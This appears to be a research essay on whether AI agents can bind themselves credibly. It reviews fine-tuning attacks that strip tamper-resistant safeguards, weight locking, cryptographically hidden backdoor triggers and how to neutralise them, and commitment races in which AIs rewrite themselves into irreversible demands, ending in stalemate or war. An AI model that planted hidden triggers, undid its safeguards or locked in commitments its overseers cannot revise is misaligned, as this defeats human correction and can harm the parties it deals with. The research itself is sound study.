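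*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, and Glarou and Jaggi describe it as substantially more durable than unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their models with 1.8 billion weights needed 13 times as much retraining as a model that had gone through unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about 1.5 at 1.03 billion weights, so the advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

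*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a training method that steers unwanted knowledge into particular weights, which developers can then delete somewhat like a line of code. Restoring the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering of the training data.

Even if reverting the change cost only 0.01% as much as pretraining, that could protect the loan if pretraining was expensive enough. A gains 15 units by cheating, so pretraining would have to cost more than 150,000 units. If it cost a million, reverting would cost 100, enough to protect at most six such loans at once. This assumes that a token costs the same in fine-tuning as in pretraining, and that A's disposition is as hard to restore as medical knowledge.

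### Changing behaviour instead of knowledge

That last assumption is doubtful. A model can lack medical knowledge because it never read any medicine, but any borrower able to turn 10 units into 30 also knows how to keep them. A better comparison is a model trained to refuse harmful requests. It may still have the relevant knowledge, and the training affects whether it uses it. These safeguards have been much less durable.

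*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes TAR, a method that simulates several steps of an attacker's fine-tuning during training and then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard would survive them. The researchers applied it to dangerous knowledge and to refusals, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand their rigorous tests.

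Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and one other defence with small changes, such as different training data or a different random starting point. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), these changes overturned the original conclusions.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, at three different speeds. A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The defended model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On one model, Llama-3.1, the six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the fastest training, while the undefended version scored 0.528.

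A defence called VAA was a near-exception. It kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was less capable from the start, averaging 0.425 on general tests compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. Nobody knows whether the defence would have lasted even longer, and Zloczower and colleagues did each run only once.

They trace the failures to the order of moves. The developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and can prepare only for a limited attack. The attacker sees the finished model and then decides how long to train. B is in as weak a position as the developer, because A's owner can start retraining after B has made the loan and continue until it is due.

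Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, varied the kind of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most effective settings for each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack met this condition and raised the model's harmfulness score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as vulnerable.

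TAR did better than most defences in these tests, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. If A lost that much ability, it might no longer be able to turn 10 units into 30, and there would be no reason to lend to it.

Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals, so drift alone could cost a borrower its disposition to repay.

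### Making all retraining expensive

A lock that works against any retraining wouldn't need to identify the disposition it protects. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines such a lock by a factor κ. The locked model must work almost as well as the original, and training it to any given level on any new task must cost at least κ times as much as training the original to that level. In the loan example, if retraining an unlocked A to keep the money would cost 0.5 units, κ has to be more than 30.

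Simple ways of locking a network's weights are easy to undo. For example, a developer can divide the weights in one layer by 1,000 and multiply those in the next layer by 1,000. In some networks this leaves every output the same but makes training difficult. Anyone who looks at the weights will notice the imbalance and can reverse it. The developer could use training to search for a subtler arrangement, but that training would have to find weights that resist training.

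Sakamoto and colleagues instead lock a network by making it need far more memory to train. A computer using a network can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but to train the network it normally has to store the results of every layer. They therefore replace parts of the network with much deeper and narrower parts that compute nearly the same thing with about as many weights. They report that the lock also withstood attackers who knew about it, including some who tried to convert the new parts back.

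However, they point out that no lock can make unlocking cost more than building an equivalent model from scratch or training a new one to imitate the locked model's answers. If either costs A's owner 12 units, no lock of this kind can secure the loan. Someone who has paid for an unlocked version can also give it to others.

### What differs when an agent binds itself

In these studies, the attacker starts with only the protected weights, but A's owner may have a saved copy of the old weights and could restore it without retraining.

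Another problem for A is that filtering and suppression have to happen during pretraining, so an existing agent can't use them on itself. It would have to train a successor from scratch, which wouldn't be worthwhile for a gain of 15 units but might be for an agent that expected to borrow thousands of times.

Some defences reviewed by Zloczower and colleagues try to make a model useless if anyone retrains it to be harmful. This deters an attacker who wants a capable model afterwards. It would deter A's owner too if A's future work was worth more than the 15 units. But an owner who planned to shut A down after taking the money would lose nothing.

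As with any lock on A's code, a permanent change to the weights protects B only if A alone controls the money.

### A trigger hidden in the new weights

The new weights might also contain a way back to the old behaviour. Suppose A repays in every test but keeps the money if a message contains a particular string of characters. This is called a backdoor. In ordinary code, B might find the line that checks for the string, but in a network the check could be spread over millions of weights.

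*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. One of its constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the key's owner wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original.

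B can't find this backdoor by trying inputs. If one string in 2¹²⁸ works and B tests a trillion random strings every second for a year, the chance of finding a working string is about one in ten billion billion. The proof depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge signatures efficiently without the key.

This construction works against a lender who can only query the model. A lender who can also read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for that case, but it only covers models that draw a set of features at random and then learn how much weight to give each one. Whoever trains such a model can tamper with the random draw so that the features look ordinary but contain a backdoor. The lender can't detect the backdoor even with the weights and all the training data.

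The stronger result doesn't cover every way of training a large language model, so it doesn't prove that A could hide a trigger from a lender who can read its weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data are different because they are not cryptographic.

In the stronger backdoor construction, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. A can't plant this backdoor if A and B choose those numbers together and both watch the training. They could do this as part of Freeman's procedure for building a successor, although B would have to watch for much longer than it takes to install a program.

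### Neutralizing a trigger without finding it

If B can't find a trigger, it may still be able to stop the trigger from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers up to a limit n, starting again from 0 when it reaches n. The program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which ones.

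Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 30 + 45, which may be one of the bad inputs. The user picks a random number, say 12, and asks three other questions instead of asking for the sum directly.

1. What is 30 + 12? The program answers 42.
2. What is 45 − 12? It answers 33.
3. What is 42 + 33? It answers 75, which is also 30 + 45.

Because the 12 was random, whoever planted the errors couldn't make these questions hit them. Each question has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so about 39% of attempts include at least one wrong answer. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With a large n, the majority after 101 attempts is wrong about 1% of the time.

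The method relies on a rule of arithmetic that connects the answer to one question with the answers to random others. Whether to repay a particular lender is not obviously such a question. B could have someone reword every message before A reads it, which would probably remove a trigger that depended on exact characters, but a better-designed trigger might survive.

For a narrow promise, B can ask for something simpler. Suppose a separate part of A controls the account, accepts only a whole-number loan amount from 1 to 1,000 and a day of the year, and stores nothing between requests. It then has 365,000 possible inputs in an ordinary year, and B can test them all. No secret string can reach this part, so a trigger elsewhere in A can't make it misbehave.

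### What computability rules out

Even if A has no hidden trigger, B would like to know that A will never revert through its own later changes. The theory of computation limits how well any method can check this. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

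No checker can correctly predict, for every borrower, whether it will ever delete its repayment rule. For any program M, we can build a borrower A that repays its debts while running M in the background, one step at a time, and deletes its repayment rule if and only if M stops. A checker that was right about every borrower could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing showed that no checker can do this.

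In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much broader claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument starts from a theorem that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next self-modification will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be.

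This doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the self-modification removes its answers for all inputs except 0. The modified program is never safe, so a checker that always outputs "no" is always right. The theorem still holds in the example because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and no algorithm can work out whether they are safe now.

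The limit is real, because the borrowers that run M in the background all repay at first and no checker can sort all of them correctly. But B doesn't have to judge every possible borrower. It can refuse any that it can't check, and A wants the loan, so A has a reason to be easy to check. For example, A could be free to rewrite everything except a small repayment program that it has no means of changing. A proof that A can't change this program or get at the money some other way would cover all later versions of A, however much they learned. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though the system loses some self-improvement. That concession undercuts the claim that only unchanging systems qualify, because this A would keep changing in every other respect.

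The preprint also argues that supervision can't help, since an overseer able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own overseer. A lender can avoid this endless chain of overseers by requiring A to prove that it would still repay after each rewrite. Finding a proof may take great ability, but a short, fixed program can check one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that A would then have to give up safe changes that it couldn't prove safe, but B can accept that loss to A.

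The preprint's argument about testing is stronger. If a checker looks only at how a system responds to a limited set of inputs, some system will respond well to those inputs and badly to others. B can improve its chances of catching misbehavior by choosing tests at random and keeping them secret. If A misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests will expose it more than 99% of the time, but they would still miss misbehavior triggered by a signature.

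B could in principle check everything a fixed neural network might do, because a fixed network on a computer with limited memory is finite, but the network's size makes this impractical. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the task is finite but compares it to chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions. A lender therefore has good reason to want the repayment rule outside the network, in a program small enough to check completely.

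## Two AIs that lock in incompatible demands

An agent that makes a commitment irreversible can't correct mistakes in it, such as a badly worded rule. It also can't withdraw a demand after finding out that another agent has locked in an incompatible one.

Schelling described such a clash in 1956. He imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller are bargaining over a house, and any price between $16,000 and $20,000 would suit them both. Whoever first makes an offer with these words wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But if they bargain by letter, and the words bind the writer as soon as he signs, the buyer may commit to paying no more than $16,000 when the seller's letter demanding at least $19,000 is already in the post. Then there is no sale, although both wanted one.

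Schelling noted that a bargainer has an advantage if everyone knows he can't receive messages. The other side can't deter him with a message, so only its restraint can prevent a stalemate. An AI agent could gain this advantage by visibly disconnecting itself from the network before it locks in a demand. If two agents do this at the same time, neither learns about the other's demand until both demands are locked in.

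### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that AI agents might rush into such stalemates. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat when resisting would be worse, and it threatens others when it expects them to give in. It therefore gains by committing before the others do. All the agents would do better if they took time to think before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

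"Early" here means before the agent learns what the other has committed to, not early in clock time. If one agent can predict another by studying its code, the second agent's commitments can influence the first before they communicate. Agents that expect others to study them this way have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo thinks becoming an updateless agent amounts to making many commitments at once.

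In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. Many years later they meet and find that they define bullying differently. Each treats the other's idea of a reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up in a war that neither can stop.

One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this outcome. Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to foresee every such mistake. Another objection is that people seldom carry out very destructive threats. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI may only have to alter its code to do so, and that others may find an AI's commitments easier to believe.

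Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he wasn't certain the problem is a big one. His argument also depends on many agents giving in to whoever commits first. If most agents would refuse, an agent would gain nothing by committing early.

### Two demands for 60

Suppose two agents, X and Y, can divide 100 units. If neither locks in a demand, they split the units equally. Each can lock itself into demanding 60 before it knows whether the other has done the same. Each cell lists X's units first.

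| | Y stays unlocked | Y locks |
|---|---|---|
| X stays unlocked | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| X locks | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

An unlocked agent that meets a locked one accepts 40, because it would get nothing by refusing. Let q be the probability that Y locks. X's average results are

60(1 − q) for locking and 50(1 − q) + 40q = 50 − 10q for staying unlocked.

Locking is better only when q, the probability that the other agent locks, is below 0.2. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each locks with probability 0.2 and averages 48 units instead of 50, because there is a 4% chance that both lock and waste all 100 units.

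Larger locked-in demands do more damage. If locking means demanding 90, an agent gains by locking whenever q, the probability that the other agent locks, is below 0.8. When each agent locks with probability 0.8, their demands clash 64% of the time and each averages only 18.

The example also shows why an agent might lock before it has a good estimate of q. X gets 60 if it locks first and Y sees this in time, but 40 if Y is first. That difference of 20 is twice what X could gain over an equal split. But acting on a hasty estimate can leave X worse off. If X believes that q is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, it locks and averages 30, when it would have averaged 45 by staying unlocked.

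The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives almost the same example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's lock only after a delay. A shorter delay would leave less time for one AI to lock in its demand before it can verify that the other already has. In the bargaining models with a revoking cost, a player could still back down after a clash by accepting that cost, but a fully irreversible lock rules this out.

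### A clause for the case where both lock

Suppose that each lock contains the clause "if you are locked too, we split equally". X then gets 60 by locking rather than 50 if Y is unlocked, and 50 rather than 40 if Y is locked. X does better by locking whatever Y does, and the same is true of Y, so both lock and each gets 50.

This works only if both locks contain the clause. If Y locks in a demand for 60 without it, X's lock could either let X accept 40 or hold X to its own demand, which would leave both with nothing. Accepting gets X 40 units this time, but it rewards Y for omitting the clause.

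| Y's lock | Y gets, if X's lock gives way | Y gets, if X's lock stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Has the clause | 50 | 50 |
| Lacks the clause | 60 | 0 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs may reject conditional locks in favor of unconditional ones, because an AI that would withdraw its demand after a clash invites others to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. If each thinks the other will probably give way to a program that always insists on one slot, both submit such programs and the meeting never takes place.

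The firm clause avoids this. X still gets 60 from an unlocked agent, and Y gains nothing by leaving the clause out. However, the clause doesn't protect X from an agent that locked itself before thinking of adding one. Their demands then conflict, and both get nothing.

X's lock must also recognize the clause in Y's. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a simple method from earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own. Comparing the code keeps the programs from each waiting to find out what the other will do. But clauses with the same effect and different wording would not match, so their owners would have to agree on the text beforehand. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that current systems lacked the transparency and commitment abilities they were studying.

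### When the fallback is in dispute

An equal split seems obvious when both agents can use all 100 units. If X can use all of them but Y can use at most 50, two standards for dividing them lead to different splits. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the agents' gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so X receives about 67 of a possible 100 and Y about 33 of a possible 50.

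If X's clause falls back on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Y's on the Nash solution, the two agents together claim about 117 units, so the fallbacks are incompatible, just as the original demands were. Kokotajlo's AIs go to war over these same two solutions. A second clause could settle conflicts between fallbacks, but the agents might disagree about that clause too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

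A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An agreement to split equally may not look like one to the agents. If X is confident that Y won't lock, it expects to get 60 by locking, so it regards 50 as a loss. Y may be just as confident that X won't lock. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that bargainers also have a reason to claim such confidence when they don't have it.

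A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that we can sometimes infer that one game will turn out better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach in either. For example, two AIs that would fight if their talks failed could agree to simulate the war instead and honour the result. They would make the same demands as before, but failed talks would destroy much less.

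A scheme by Sauerberg and Oesterheld works for the 100 units if X and Y can make a binding agreement before either locks in a demand.

1. Instead of locking, each agent secretly writes down "lock" or "no lock". They agree to divide the units as the table of demands would have divided them.
2. If both write "lock", they collect the 100 units and hand them all to an outside buyer. Each is left with nothing, as after a real clash.
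3. The buyer pays for this right in advance, and X and Y share the price.

Each agent has exactly as much reason to write "lock" as it had to lock. If the buyer expects each of them to do so with probability 0.2, there is a 4% chance that both will, so the right to 100 units in that case is worth 4 units. If the agents split this equally, each receives 2 units on top of its average of 48, which brings it back to 50. They still have to agree on how to divide the 4 units, but this is a much smaller dispute.

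The scheme has to keep the sale from affecting what X and Y write. They must not learn the price before they choose, because it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. They also must not commit to writing "lock" before the sale in order to raise the price.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a change of goals. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves her market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he really cares about. The agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

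Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models this goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses worked much better than simply instructing it. So did splitting the task into three separate requests, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the ordinary threat and then responded to the translation. Splitting the task also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

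Alice will change her threat only if she believes the agent has the surrogate goal. Bob therefore faces the same problem as a borrower that claims to care about its lender. The three-step method is especially easy to undo because its steps are in ordinary code around the model, and Bob can remove that code.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study renegotiation, in which each agent keeps its original demand but also names a better outcome to use if the demands clash. If both name the same outcome, they carry it out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe about each other, each should be willing to settle for the least it could get in any efficient deal. If X and Y can each demand at most 60, each gets 40 after a clash, which is no worse than if it had given way.

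But this safety net could encourage both agents to lock. Locking would now get an agent 60 instead of 50 if the other stays unlocked, and if the other locks, the agent would get 40 either way. If both always lock, each gets 40, less than the 48 they averaged without the safety net. If they still locked with a probability of 0.2, they would average 49.6. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and it considers the exact condition an open question.

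Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games and looked for safe Pareto improvements that used written choices like those above, but no outside buyer. They found one in 9% of the games, or 46% if the players could also pay each other. With payments, in 33% of all games only one player could gain, and in another 8% both could gain but preferred different improvements. Real disputes may differ greatly from games with random payoffs.

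A hasty commitment can rule out these remedies. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A seemingly sensible safety rule could also block them. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war kills everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. It expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, and plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent AIs from using them.

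### Locks that expire or open by agreement

An agent can also limit the damage from a clash by making its lock temporary or by letting the two agents open it together. Suppose the 100 units shrink while the agents wait, and 70 are left when a temporary lock expires.

| X's lock on 60 | X gets, if Y is unlocked | X gets, if Y has the same lock |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 60 | 0 |
| With the firm clause | 60 | 50 |
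| Expires when 70 units are left | 60 | 35 |
| Opens if both agree | 50, if Y holds out | 50, if they agree to split equally |

The temporary lock is as credible as a permanent one here. An unlocked Y can take 40 now or wait and get 35, half of the remaining 70, so it takes the 40. If 90 units were left when the lock expired, Y would wait for 45. The lock therefore has to last until fewer than 80 units remain. In Schelling's political example, a law fixes the American negotiators' position and Congress will not meet again in time to change it. Congress can amend the law later, but the other governments can't wait that long.

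However, a milder clash makes locking more attractive. With the temporary lock, X does better by locking whenever q is below 2/3. If both agents lock with probability 2/3, each averages about 43 units, compared with 48 under permanent locks. Expiry rules out the worst result but can make clashes so common that the agents do worse on average.

A lock that opens by agreement loses much more credibility. Suppose only X has locked. Y can refuse the 40 units and propose that they open the lock and split equally. X would rather have 50 than nothing, so Y has a reason to hold out. Schelling pointed out that any loophole the other side can see weakens a threat. The promise in the loan example doesn't have this weakness, because only the lender can release it.

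Even after both agents have locked in their demands, they may disagree about how to open the locks. Schelling observed that after a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment, but different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. Each agent would prefer to open only the other's lock. They could give the keys to a third party that opens both locks on proof of a clash and divides the units equally. This would work like the firm clause, as long as neither agent could bribe the third party to open a lock at another time.

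### Whether capable AIs would solve the problem easily

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to rush to commit. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can put off looking for as long as it likes. Two such agents would think carefully, choose demands close to half, and then look.

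The essay also proposes a rule for small overlaps. Suppose that each agent demands 51 units. Each destroys anything beyond 49 that the other takes, and then another half unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Each round of destruction leaves both agents shorter and so causes more destruction, but the amounts shrink. The final share s satisfies

s = 49 − ½(51 − s), so s = 47.

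Under the same rule, two demands for 60 would leave each agent with 20 units instead of nothing. The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 at no risk. It would get 70 from an agent that asked for only 30, and 49 from one that asked for 51, which is the most it could have got from that agent.

On 13 April, the essay's author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, with the doubt being that an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be swayed by its threats before committing itself. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent decides to give way to anyone who became immovable without knowing that it would give way. This exception seems harmless, because it can't have encouraged them to become immovable. But if many agents adopt it, those that lock in a large demand without thinking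 do best, so agents again have a reason to race to commit. The author now thinks the proposal might still keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter on the essay gave a different reason for optimism. Refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the agent making the offer can no longer change its mind. If agents can foresee such refusals, they have no reason to lock in unfair demands. The author thought this might be closer to the truth, but had become less certain that commitment races end fairly. Refusals deter only agents that foresee them, and an agent that commits in a hurry may not.
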